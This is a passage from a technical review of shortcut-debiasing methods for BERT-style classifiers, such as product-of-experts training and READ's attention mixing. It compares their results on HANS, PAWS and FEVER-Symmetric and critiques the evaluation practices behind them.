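Suppose each word's shared value is a single number: 1 for "doctor", 1 for "actor" and −1 for "by". The attention step outputs 0.80 with the biased attention, 0.40 with the main attention and 0.44 with the mixture. Since 0.44 = 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80, mixing the attention gives the same result as mixing the outputs.

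During training, the main attention adapts to the mixture. If the ensemble loss is lowest at some mixed distribution, the main attention has to supply whatever the biased attention doesn't:

*A*(main) = (*A*(mixed) − α · *A*(biased)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.1, this moves the main attention away from the biased attention by one ninth of the difference between the mixed and biased distributions. If the loss is lowest at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the main attention becomes about (0.38, 0.30, 0.32). When the biased model is removed, "by" gets 32% of the attention instead of 30%.

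The correction is small, and it disappears when the biased attention already equals the distribution that is best for the ensemble loss, since the main attention then learns the same distribution. This weakens Wang and colleagues' intuition that both models tend to capture the same spurious patterns and that the remainder is therefore free of them, because mixing two identical distributions removes nothing. The main attention moves away from the shortcut only if something else, such as the product, makes a different distribution better for the ensemble loss.

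### Why the method adds attention instead of multiplying it

Wang and colleagues report that training became unstable and the models failed when they multiplied the attention distributions as well as the predictions, but they give no scores. They explain the failure with a two-token example in which the ensemble attention is (10⁻⁸, 1 − 10⁻⁸) and the biased attention is (10⁻⁶, 1 − 10⁻⁶). According to their footnote, the main attention would have to be about (0.99, 0.01), so nearly all of it would go to a token that hardly matters.

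The arithmetic is backwards. Dividing the first weights gives 0.01 and dividing the second gives almost exactly 1, so the main attention after renormalising is about (0.01, 0.99). The unimportant token gets far more attention than before, but still only 1%.

The argument still holds if the two distributions are swapped. If the first token has an ensemble weight of 10⁻⁶ and a biased weight of 10⁻⁸, the main attention does come to (0.99, 0.01). A tiny change in how the biased model treats a comma could then redirect almost all of the main model's attention. With addition, the main attention on the first token would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

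The three-word example shows the difference at ordinary weights. In both cases, the combined attention is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

| Word | Biased attention | Main attention if added | Main attention if multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| "actor" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| "by" | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The upper layers train on the combined attention but use only the main attention at test time. With addition and α = 0.1, removing the biased attention moves at most 10% of the weight between tokens, but with multiplication there is no such limit. Predictions can in principle have the same mismatch, but their product covers only two or three labels, while an attention distribution covers every token in the pair, many with weights near zero.

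Addition also has a limit, because the mixed attention can't fall below α times the biased attention. Wang and colleagues describe α as the control against correcting too much. They set it to 0.1 for all three tasks but don't explain how they chose it. At that value, a token with a biased weight of 0.6 keeps at least 6% of the attention throughout training.

### Results on the three challenge sets

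Wang and colleagues trained BERT-base for five epochs on each task and averaged the results of five runs. They chose the checkpoint by the main model's in-distribution score, which complies with the rule against using challenge data. The table gives F1 for QQP and PAWS and accuracy for the rest, with standard deviations for READ.

| Test set | BERT | READ, main model | READ, ensemble prediction |
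|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.8 | 79.6 ± 0.7 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| HANS | 60.2 | 73.1 ± 0.7 | 64.8 ± 1.2 |
| FEVER | 87.0 | 79.2 ± 1.9 | 84.3 ± 1.1 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 57.7 | 68.7 ± 2.1 | 55.3 ± 1.8 |
| QQP | 88.4 | 84.5 ± 0.3 | 87.7 ± 0.0 |
| PAWS | 44.0 | 46.7 ± 1.7 | 44.8 ± 0.7 |

The gains of 12.9 points on HANS and 11.0 on FEVER-Symmetric are far larger than the variation between runs. Without separate scores for the two halves of HANS, we can't tell how many true entailments the main model now rejects.

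The gain on PAWS means little, since BERT and READ both score below the F1 of about 48 that a model would get by always answering "paraphrase". That F1 is calculated from label shares reported by Zhang and colleagues, which cover the training pairs as well as the test pairs. If paraphrases made up 28% of the test pairs instead of 31%, always answering "paraphrase" would score 44, the same as BERT. READ is therefore at best slightly better than a model that ignores its input.

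READ's in-distribution losses are large, at 5.2 points on MNLI, 7.8 on FEVER and 3.9 on QQP. Wang and colleagues attribute them to an inherent trade-off, in which a robust classifier has to give up features that work on ordinary data. But that doesn't explain why READ loses more than other methods with similar robustness. Wang and colleagues also don't compare READ with the one-stage product of experts from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, which came within about one standard deviation of READ on FEVER-Symmetric without any in-distribution loss. That method did have the advantage of a biased model built for the claim-only shortcut.

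The ensemble prediction's scores also suggest that the trade-off is only part of the explanation. The ensemble includes the biased model, so it can still use the shortcut, yet it scores 1.2 points below BERT on MNLI and 2.7 below on FEVER. Another possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the two losses compete for the shared weights.

Wang and colleagues recommend the ensemble prediction to developers who care most about in-distribution accuracy, since it needs no further training. This is poor advice for FEVER, where ordinary BERT scores higher than the ensemble on both test sets. The ensemble might be a reasonable compromise on MNLI, where it scores 4.6 points higher than BERT on HANS but 1.2 points lower on ordinary data.

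### What the product alone would have scored

READ differs from ordinary training in using the product, separate query and key weights, and mixed attention. To measure what the attention changes add, we would need a model with the same shared layers and product but ordinary attention, and neither the paper's main table nor its appendix includes one. Wang and colleagues credit the attention correction with READ's 1.9-point lead on HANS over the method of Ghaddar and colleagues, but that method reweights examples instead of multiplying predictions, so the two methods differ in more than attention.

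Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe two methods in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*. DePoE puts a classifier on the CLS vector of BERT's fourth layer and combines its predictions with the main model's in a product of experts. DeRC, the method they prefer, adds the fourth layer's CLS vector to the last layer's before the main classification head during training, and omits the fourth-layer vector at test time.

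| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.5 | 62.3 | 85.9 | 64.4 |
| DePoE | 83.6 | 62.6 | 78.0 | 68.0 |
| DeRC | 82.8 | 72.6 | 88.1 | 71.9 |

If DePoE is a fair substitute for the missing baseline, the product contributes almost nothing on HANS, and the attention changes account for nearly all of READ's gain there. On FEVER, DePoE lost 7.9 points in-distribution, about as much as READ, so READ's loss might come mostly from combining a product with a lower-layer classifier rather than from the attention changes.

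DePoE is a weak substitute, however. The DeRC paper describes it in two sentences, which don't specify whether the lower classifier was still learning while the main model trained. The paper gives no standard deviations, and its FEVER-Symmetric baseline is 6.7 points above the READ paper's, probably because the two papers used different versions of the test set.

DeRC is also, in effect, a product of experts, whose second expert applies the main model's own head to a vector from layer 4. This is because the main head is linear, so applying it to the sum of two vectors gives the sum of two sets of logits. Two products built on the same layer therefore differ by ten points on HANS, so it is hard to guess how READ's own product would have done without the attention changes.

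DeRC comes within half a point of READ on HANS and loses only 1.7 points on MNLI, without changing attention. Its biased loss also trains the lower layers, which the paper says is deliberate, so that the fourth layer encodes the shortcut and the last layer can ignore it. A main model can evidently become about as robust as READ even when it is built on layers trained to encode the shortcut.

The size of READ's gain doesn't isolate the role of attention either. In *UNMASK*, a version of product-of-experts training with ordinary attention raised BERT's HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points, almost as much as READ did, but from a much lower baseline.

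Even a comparison with a plain product of experts would not show which of the two attention changes matters. That would require a variant that sets α to zero but keeps separate query and key weights, which Wang and colleagues don't report. This variant would stop the mixing but still prevent the biased loss from changing the main model's attention weights. The separate weights could well matter more, since the mixing shifts attention by only a ninth of a difference.

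### Attention on PAWS

To check whether READ changes attention as intended, Wang and colleagues measured attention from the CLS token to other tokens in PAWS pairs. They compared the last shared layer of READ with the same layer of ordinary BERT, averaging attention per token separately for words that occur in both sentences and words that occur in only one. Non-overlapping words received 0.25 percentage points less attention than overlapping ones in BERT, but 0.27 points more in READ. Both patterns held for paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

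A shift of half a percentage point is small but not negligible. In a pair with 25 tokens in total, the average attention weight is 4%, so the shift is about an eighth of that. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the shift varies between runs. They also don't compare against a model trained with the product of experts but ordinary attention, so the product may have caused the shift, rather than the change to attention.

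It also can't explain much of the robustness. Many PAWS pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, so they have no non-overlapping words to attend to. In HANS, where READ gained most, every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. A model has to identify which word plays which role, and attention from the CLS token in one lower layer is little evidence of whether it does.

Attention weights can mislead, and Eshuijs and colleagues warn against using them alone to identify shortcuts because redundant information can distort them. Interventions are more informative. When the researchers switched off the heads that carried the effect of actors' names, the accuracy lost to misleading names fell from 30 points to 6. Intervening on attention can therefore be a good way to counter a shortcut, at least when the shortcut is a name and the heads that use it are known.

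A cruder intervention had much less effect on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) multiplied the output of several attention heads in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, by 1.5. These heads help link a word such as "what" to the place in the sentence where it belongs. HANS accuracy rose from 52.3% to 54.9% in a single run. The experiment tests READ's idea only loosely, because it changed how strongly the heads acted rather than where they attended.

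Attention can also be supervised directly. In *HuaSLIM*, Ren and Xiong (2023) add an attention layer on top of the encoder and train its weights to match simulated human reading times, with the squared difference as an extra loss. They report better out-of-distribution results without a loss of in-distribution accuracy. Their target comes from outside the dataset, whereas READ defines good attention only by contrast with the biased model's. READ therefore can't correct for a shortcut that the biased attention doesn't capture, and Wang and colleagues don't report what their biased attention looks like.

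### What the models still share

READ separates the queries and keys, which make up about a sixth of the parameters in a BERT layer. The two models share the rest, including the value weights and the feed-forward network that processes each token after attention. The biased loss trains all of these shared parameters, so the argument that it strengthens shortcut information in shared layers still applies.

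This matters most for shortcuts that depend on a single word. If the vector for "not" already signals contradiction, changing the attention distribution affects how much of that signal reaches the CLS token, but not the signal itself. In GPT-2, Eshuijs and colleagues found that the late attention heads use both their keys and their values to read what feed-forward layers had added to an actor's name. READ leaves the values uncorrected, and with four shared layers it doesn't correct attention in the upper eight. BERT may process negation or word overlap differently, and the FEVER result shows that READ can reduce reliance on a claim-only shortcut even though the values are shared.

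Wang and colleagues also varied the number of shared layers, up to all twelve. With all twelve shared, the biased model is as large as the main one, and the two differ only in their queries, keys and classification heads. The best versions shared few layers, but on HANS the version that shared all twelve still roughly matched the best earlier method, which had scored 71.2%. Wang and colleagues also describe that version as effective on PAWS, although the scores there mean little. They do not make this claim for FEVER-Symmetric.

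The READ paper concludes that the biased model need not be weak, because separate attention lets it concentrate on spurious patterns. This is surprising given that in Clark and colleagues' experiments, pairing two models of equal capacity often worked less well than ordinary training. The gradients may explain part of the difference. In Clark and colleagues' design, the ensemble loss could train the whole biased model, whereas in READ it can't update the biased attention weights or the biased head.

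A biased model with twelve layers and its own cross-entropy loss is close to an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, so it should learn much of the real task as well as the shortcut. The product would then push the main model away from both. Sharing may be why the main model does well on HANS. The biased loss would train the shared values and feed-forward networks on the task, and the main attention would then use those features differently. In-distribution scores for the twelve-layer version would show whether the main model had lost part of the task, but Wang and colleagues report this comparison only on the challenge sets.

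The twelve-layer result is nevertheless the paper's most direct evidence about shared layers. The biased loss trained most of the encoder at full strength, and the main model still resisted the overlap shortcut far better than ordinary BERT. Overlap is a relation between words, which attention has to compute, so separate queries and keys may be enough to keep the models distinct. The paper makes no similar claim for FEVER-Symmetric, which would fit this explanation, since single words in the claim being verified carry that shortcut and the models share the values that represent them. But with 717 test pairs and a standard deviation of about two points, FEVER-Symmetric is too noisy to confirm or rule out this explanation.

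## Checking whether one-stage training worked

Most published comparisons between one-stage and two-stage training also change the biased model or the training settings. Mendelson and Belinkov come closest to a controlled comparison. They reimplemented the methods in one codebase and trained BERT as the main model with TinyBERT as the biased model, using both one-stage and two-stage training, with five random seeds each. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the classification head's starting weights and the order of the examples.

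### One stage or two with the same biased model

The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation over the five runs. The HANS rows cover only non-entailed pairs, where the shortcut fails.

| Training data and test | Product, two-stage | Product, one-stage | Focal loss, two-stage | Focal loss, one-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS overlap | 63.5 ± 5.5 | 73.1 ± 6.6 | 75.3 ± 4.8 | 74.0 ± 5.8 |
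| MNLI, HANS subsequence | 13.2 ± 4.2 | 27.2 ± 5.2 | 45.9 ± 6.9 | 57.6 ± 9.6 |
| SNLI, HANS overlap | 64.6 ± 9.3 | 70.8 ± 5.1 | 55.7 ± 8.7 | 69.4 ± 8.2 |
| SNLI, HANS subsequence | 13.5 ± 4.8 | 15.6 ± 6.8 | 6.9 ± 4.3 | 13.6 ± 6.7 |
| MNLI, hard set | 77.8 ± 0.9 | 76.8 ± 0.1 | 76.5 ± 0.0 | 75.6 ± 0.4 |
| SNLI, hard set | 81.4 ± 0.4 | 80.4 ± 0.3 | 80.5 ± 0.9 | 80.1 ± 0.6 |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | 61.0 ± 3.6 | 61.4 ± 3.2 | 62.2 ± 3.9 | 60.5 ± 2.5 |

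With the product of experts, one-stage training scored higher in all four HANS rows, about the same on FEVER-Symmetric, and a point lower on both hard sets. A t-test on these figures suggests that chance would rarely produce the two HANS gains on MNLI or the loss on the SNLI hard set. The other differences could be noise. One-stage training therefore seems to work better against the word-overlap shortcut, at least on MNLI, and slightly worse against cues in the hypothesis.

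With the focal loss, one-stage training gave no consistent gain. It scored higher in three of the HANS rows and lower everywhere else. This comparison is also harder to interpret, because Mendelson and Belinkov set the exponent γ to 2 for most models but to 1 for one-stage training with TinyBERT, where it gave better in-distribution accuracy. The one-stage models therefore had a weaker correction as well as a different schedule.

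Even the HANS gains with the product of experts are hard to interpret. The tables don't include accuracy on entailed pairs or in-distribution accuracy, so the one-stage model may have just answered "entailment" less often. TinyBERT is also a separate network, so the comparison doesn't cover biased and main models that share layers.

Some results are missing because several methods did not converge, Mendelson and Belinkov report, notably the product and the focal loss with a BERT trained on few examples as the biased model. They suspect that these methods are more sensitive to the choice of biased model. However, Utama and colleagues got the two-stage product to work with such a model. Mendelson and Belinkov don't say how often training failed, or whether it failed more often in one stage than in two.

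Joint training mattered much more in Clark and colleagues' 2020 experiments, where training the lower-capacity model first and then freezing it gave the poor results mentioned earlier, though they report no scores for this. They chose lower-capacity models that did well when trained alone, whereas TinyBERT is weak. Whether one stage beats two probably depends on how much of the task the biased model would learn by itself.

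### A test protocol

To find out whether one-stage training helped, a developer needs at least four versions of the main model, trained on the same data:

1. One trained with plain cross-entropy. A baseline from another paper is a poor substitute, because ordinary BERT's HANS score ranges from 52.4% to 62.4% in the studies described above.
2. One trained with the product against the same biased model, frozen.
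3. One trained in one stage with reweighting instead of the product, to show whether the product's larger gradients on the exceptions matter.
4. One trained with the one-stage product.

The developer can get the frozen biased model for the second version by training it alone, as in the ordinary two-stage method, or by freezing the finished biased model from the one-stage run and training a new main model against it. If this new main model does as well as the one-stage main model, joint training helped by producing a better biased model. If it does worse, the one-stage main model benefited from a biased model that changed during training. When the two models share layers, the frozen biased model needs its own copy of them.

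The number of seeds needed depends on how small a difference the comparison must detect. On non-entailed HANS pairs, Sanh and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 6 points for ordinary BERT. At that level, it takes about 7 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 24 to detect a 5-point one, so the usual five or six runs are enough only for large effects. Mendelson and Belinkov's ordinary BERT varied even more, averaging 38.9% on the non-entailed overlap pairs with a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

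The developer should report accuracy on in-distribution data, on both halves of HANS, and on a test of at least one shortcut that the biased model does not target. The developer can also check the correlation between the two models' losses on individual examples, which needs no challenge set. Sanh and colleagues did this, following Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. A correlation near 1 means that both models have their highest losses on the same examples. As expected, the correlation was lower for the product alone than for the product with added cross-entropy. But over-correction also lowers the correlation, so a low value isn't proof that the main model is robust.

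### The same average from different models

Sanh and colleagues list separate scores for the two halves of HANS, which show why the overall score is not enough. The second row is the 2019 product of experts, whose biased model uses hand-built overlap features. The third is their own product of experts, which uses TinyBERT as the biased model and adds a cross-entropy loss.

| Model | Entailed | Non-entailed | Mean |
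|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| Product, overlap features | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| Product and cross-entropy, TinyBERT | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |

Both debiased models improve the mean by 5.5 points, but the first gains 44 points on non-entailed pairs and loses 33 on entailed ones, while the second gains 15 and loses 4. A developer who looked only at the mean would consider them equally good, although the first rejects more than a third of the true entailments.

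The mean can rise even when a model gets no better at telling the two halves apart. Suppose the model scores each pair for entailment and answers "entailment" above some threshold, and the scores in each half follow bell curves of equal width. Ordinary BERT's two accuracies then imply that the centres of the curves are about 1.46 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold alone could bring the mean to about 77%, above READ's 73.1%. The distances for the two debiased models are about 0.93 and 1.38, so neither would separate the halves better than ordinary BERT.

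The bell curves are a rough assumption, because HANS mixes thirty sentence templates and these accuracies are averages over several runs. A developer can avoid the assumption by calculating the *area under the ROC curve*, which is the probability that a random entailed pair gets a higher entailment score than a random non-entailed one. This area doesn't depend on the threshold.

Unequal label shares cause a similar problem on PAWS. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 28.2% of the test pairs from Quora are paraphrases. This confirms that the BERT baseline in the READ paper scores no better than always answering "paraphrase". Liu and colleagues instead average the F1 of both classes, weighted by class size. Always answering "not a paraphrase" scores 60.0 on this measure.

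Liu and colleagues removed 90% of BERT's weights in several ways. One version scored 71.6 on QQP and 55.7 on PAWS, while another scored 79.5 on QQP and 46.6 on PAWS, so the version that was worse on QQP looked more robust. They conclude that a gain on PAWS should count only if the score on ordinary data doesn't fall much.

### Switching to another shortcut

A main model can also stop using one shortcut and start using another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, trained BERT on small two-label datasets to which they had added two shortcuts. One was a word that indicated the label, and the other was a match between parts of the two sentences. They debiased the model against only the word shortcut, using fixed probabilities instead of a trained biased model.

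The table shows how often the model's answer agreed with each shortcut, averaged over five seeds. A value of 0.5 means the shortcut has no influence. Each cell gives the result of ordinary training, then of product-of-experts training.

| Task | Word shortcut (targeted) | Matching shortcut (untargeted) | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
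| Logical "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100.0% → 93.8% |
| Pronouns that need common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

On two of the tasks, the model now follows the matching shortcut every time, although all three models would look successful if we tested only the word shortcut. We should expect this because the product discourages only what the biased model predicts. The matching shortcut is still useful for the other examples and is easier to learn than the task. Reweighting had the same effect.

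Shortcuts in real datasets have more exceptions, and the effect there seems milder. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' main model scored only slightly lower on HANS when they targeted cues in the hypothesis alone. A second biased model can keep the main model from switching to a second shortcut, but a developer can add one only after finding that shortcut.

### Tuning on the challenge set

Many of these methods have settings to choose, such as the layer of the biased classifier or the weight of its loss. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned theirs on the challenge sets, which they admit is not ideal. They cite two papers by Clark and colleagues, one by Grand and Belinkov, and the one by Sanh and colleagues as precedents.

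Tuning this way inflates scores for two reasons. The first is that it favors lucky runs. Suppose ten settings are equally good and HANS scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. If a developer tries each setting once, the best of the ten scores will be about 5 points too high on average. Scoring new runs of the chosen setting removes this error.

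The second problem is that the developer uses knowledge of the test to choose a setting, and new runs don't help with that. On HANS, for example, a developer may end up with whatever setting rejects entailment at the best rate for that test. That setting could do badly on data where overlap is a weaker or stronger sign of entailment.

In 2020, Clark and colleagues tuned more carefully, using separate development sets from the same source as the challenge sets. For visual question answering, where earlier work had tuned on the test set, they held out 40,000 test examples for tuning. They never tuned on HANS, so their score there is a fairer estimate of robustness to a shortcut they had not tuned for.

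Tuning on in-distribution data avoids using the challenge set, but it favours weak corrections because the shortcut still works on that data. Mendelson and Belinkov's one-stage models, for example, have a smaller γ. Liu and colleagues saw a related problem when they used a debiasing loss to choose which weights to remove from a fine-tuned BERT. In-distribution accuracy peaked before the model had become robust, so they ignored the first 70% of training and picked the checkpoint with the highest in-distribution accuracy from the rest.

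Wang and colleagues chose READ's checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy, so its scores should be closer to what a developer without challenge data would get. This also makes its small lead on HANS over Ghaddar and colleagues' method more impressive. But the rule covers only the choice of checkpoint, so they may have chosen the mixing weight or the number of shared layers differently.

A developer without challenge data can build a hard set from the development data without new annotation. Tuning on this set and testing on HANS, as Clark and colleagues did, keeps the shortcut targeted in tuning separate from the one targeted in testing.

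### Is lower in-distribution accuracy a necessary price?

Part of the loss is unavoidable because some sentence pairs don't settle the label, and for those pairs a shortcut is real evidence of how the annotators labelled them. The artificial Indicator shortcut described earlier shows how large this part can be. A model trained the ordinary way scored 7.6 points higher with informative tokens than with random ones, and a model that ignores the token loses most of that difference.

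We don't know how much of the accuracy loss is unavoidable in real datasets, but the unavoidable part can't explain why similar methods lose such different amounts. With a frozen hypothesis-only model on MNLI, Clark and colleagues' main model lost 7.4 points of ordinary accuracy in 2020, while Xiong and colleagues' lost only one. Both main models scored between 79% and 80% on similar hard sets.

Clark and colleagues' one-stage method can also be compared across several tasks with their frozen models, each built for a known shortcut. Each cell gives out-of-distribution accuracy, then in-distribution accuracy, for the main model alone. The last three rows come from a small experiment with handwritten digits, where added colours matched the label 90% of the time.

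| Data and shortcut | Ordinary | One-stage, mixed capacity | Frozen model of the known shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, hard set | 75.6 / 84.3 | 77.6 / 83.3 | 79.8 / 76.9 |
| Visual question answering | 57.7 / 77.0 | 66.1 / 72.7 | 70.3 / 70.8 |
| Animal photographs, hardest backgrounds | 78.4 / 90.7 | 80.0 / 90.1 | 87.7 / 78.4 |
| Digits, coloured background | 67.8 / 95.5 | 81.2 / 93.9 | 84.6 / 91.2 |
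| Digits, one coloured patch among 25 | 58.5 / 90.3 | 74.3 / 86.7 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Digits, pairs of coloured stripes | 88.8 / 94.7 | 92.4 / 93.7 | 91.3 / 91.6 |

The one-stage model kept more in-distribution accuracy in every row, although its training did not specify the shortcut. In the first four rows it was also less robust, so, as Clark and colleagues mention, it may have kept accuracy by removing only part of the shortcut. That can't be the whole explanation, because the one-stage model did better on both tests in the last two rows. Clark and colleagues also suggest that joint training may improve the main model more generally.

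Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that BERT can handle the HANS sentences without losing much accuracy on MNLI. They took an ordinary BERT fine-tuned on MNLI and removed between 20% and 70% of its weights without changing the others. When they used HANS-style training examples to choose which weights to remove, the remaining network scored nearly 100% on HANS and close to the full model on MNLI. A developer without such examples couldn't use this method.

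A main model can make up for a lost shortcut only if it can learn the task. Ravichander and colleagues also built datasets with a single shortcut and removed its influence almost completely. On the common-sense task, BERT's accuracy on examples without the shortcut stayed near chance (50%) with every debiasing method, so the model had learned only the shortcut.

### From symptom to remedy

The table summarises how to interpret a disappointing result. The remedies are starting points, and several have worked in only one or two studies.

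| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The main model scores like ordinary BERT on every test | The biased model is rarely confident, or learns the shortcut too late | Raise its learning rate, train it alone for a short time first, or move its classifier up a layer |
| Non-entailed HANS pairs improve, but entailed pairs get much worse | Over-correction, often from an overconfident biased model | Soften the biased predictions, or add ordinary cross-entropy on the main model |
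| In-distribution and challenge-set accuracy both fall | The biased model is learning the task | Use a smaller biased model or a lower layer, or give hard examples less weight in its loss |
| In-distribution accuracy falls below guessing | The main model is predicting against a strong biased model | Replace the biased model |
| The ensemble does well, but the main model does badly alone | The biased model has taken over part of the task | Lower λ, or block the ensemble loss from changing the biased model |
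| The targeted shortcut weakens, but another test gets worse | The main model has switched to a second shortcut | Add a biased model for the second shortcut |
| PAWS improves while QQP gets worse | The model rejects more pairs of every kind | Report each label separately and compare with a constant answer |
| Results differ widely between seeds | Ordinary variation in fine-tuning, or too few examples that contradict the shortcut | Run more seeds, count those examples, and report failed runs |
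| A frozen biased model works equally well | Joint training adds nothing here | Use two stages, which allow calibration before the main model trains |

### Larger and newer models

Nearly all of the results so far come from BERT-base. Liu and colleagues applied the two-stage product, with a biased model built on word overlap, to two stronger encoders. RoBERTa-base rose from 68.3% to 76.2% on HANS and BERT-large from 69.4% to 76.3%, while each lost only about 0.6 points on MNLI. These are averages over four runs, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.4 points on HANS, so the gains clearly exceed the noise. Stronger encoders start with higher HANS scores but still benefit from the product.

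The broadest comparison for one-stage training is in Cheng and Amiri's *FAIRFLOW* (2025). They tested the one-stage product, READ and their own method on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, an older generative language model that they used as a classifier. The stress test contains several kinds of hard examples and doesn't focus on word overlap.

| Encoder | Training | MNLI | HANS | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
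| BERT | Ordinary | 84.4% | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| BERT | One-stage product | 83.8% | 66.3% | 57.8% |
| BERT | READ | 79.6% | 68.4% | 58.3% |
| BERT | FairFlow | 84.9% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 88.1% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa | One-stage product | 88.3% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| RoBERTa | READ | 85.3% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| RoBERTa | FairFlow | 88.3% | 70.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 80.4% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
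| GPT-2 | One-stage product | 78.1% | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 | READ | 77.5% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| GPT-2 | FairFlow | 82.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% |

One-stage product-of-experts training gained 5.6 points on HANS with BERT and 3.1 with RoBERTa, but lost a point with GPT-2. With RoBERTa, it also lost 2.7 points on the stress test, which may be another case of a model switching shortcuts. READ lost between 2.8 and 4.8 points on MNLI with all three encoders, so its in-distribution loss is not specific to BERT.

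FairFlow trains the model to be undecided when its input lacks the information needed for an answer. During training, Cheng and Amiri delete one of the two sentences or half of the words, shuffle the words, use only the first two encoder layers, or set 90% of the final vector to zero. A separate small network makes a prediction for each kind of damage. An added loss pulls these predictions towards equal probabilities for all labels, and pulls predictions for intact examples with the same label towards each other.

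In the methods described earlier, a classifier on the lower layers learns the shortcut, whereas in FairFlow it learns to give every label equal probability. When Cheng and Amiri added only the two-layer branch to ordinary BERT, its HANS score rose from 56.2% to 65.4%. It is unclear why this works. The small network could produce equal probabilities by ignoring its input, which would leave the shared layers unchanged. Some of the gain may therefore come from the part of the loss that groups intact examples by label.

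The comparison has several weaknesses. Cheng and Amiri give no standard deviations for these scores, and their tables contain two different HANS scores for ordinary BERT, 60.7% and 56.2%. They describe the biased model in the one-stage product as hypothesis-only, but the product's score of 66.3% is the one Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported with an overlap model. With a hypothesis-only model, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got 60.4%. READ's MNLI score is the same as in Wang and colleagues' paper, but its HANS score is 4.7 points below the 73.1% reported there. With that original score, READ would beat FairFlow on HANS, though not on MNLI.

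Ravichander and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with DeBERTa-large, a newer and stronger encoder than BERT. It also switched to the shortcut they had not targeted, so stronger encoders still need to be tested for other shortcuts.

The formulas for the product and its optimum, as well as the test protocol, apply to any classifier that produces probabilities, whatever its size. The practical settings probably don't transfer between models, because the best layer for a biased classifier, its learning rate and the right amount of training all depend on what the encoder learns first. BERT-base's HANS scores also don't show how strongly a current language model relies on word overlap. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% in the attention experiment described earlier, but it is far smaller than the leading models.

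Training could also be unstable when a generative model is fine-tuned to write out its answers. Such a model predicts one token at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, most of which have probabilities close to zero. When two such distributions are multiplied, a tiny probability from the biased model can have a very large effect on what the main model learns, which is also why multiplying attention was unstable in READ. If the answer is always one of a few label words, the developer can restrict the product to those words, and the problem becomes ordinary classification again. For longer answers, the biased model would also need to predict every token, but a hypothesis-only classifier or a set of overlap features predicts only the label.
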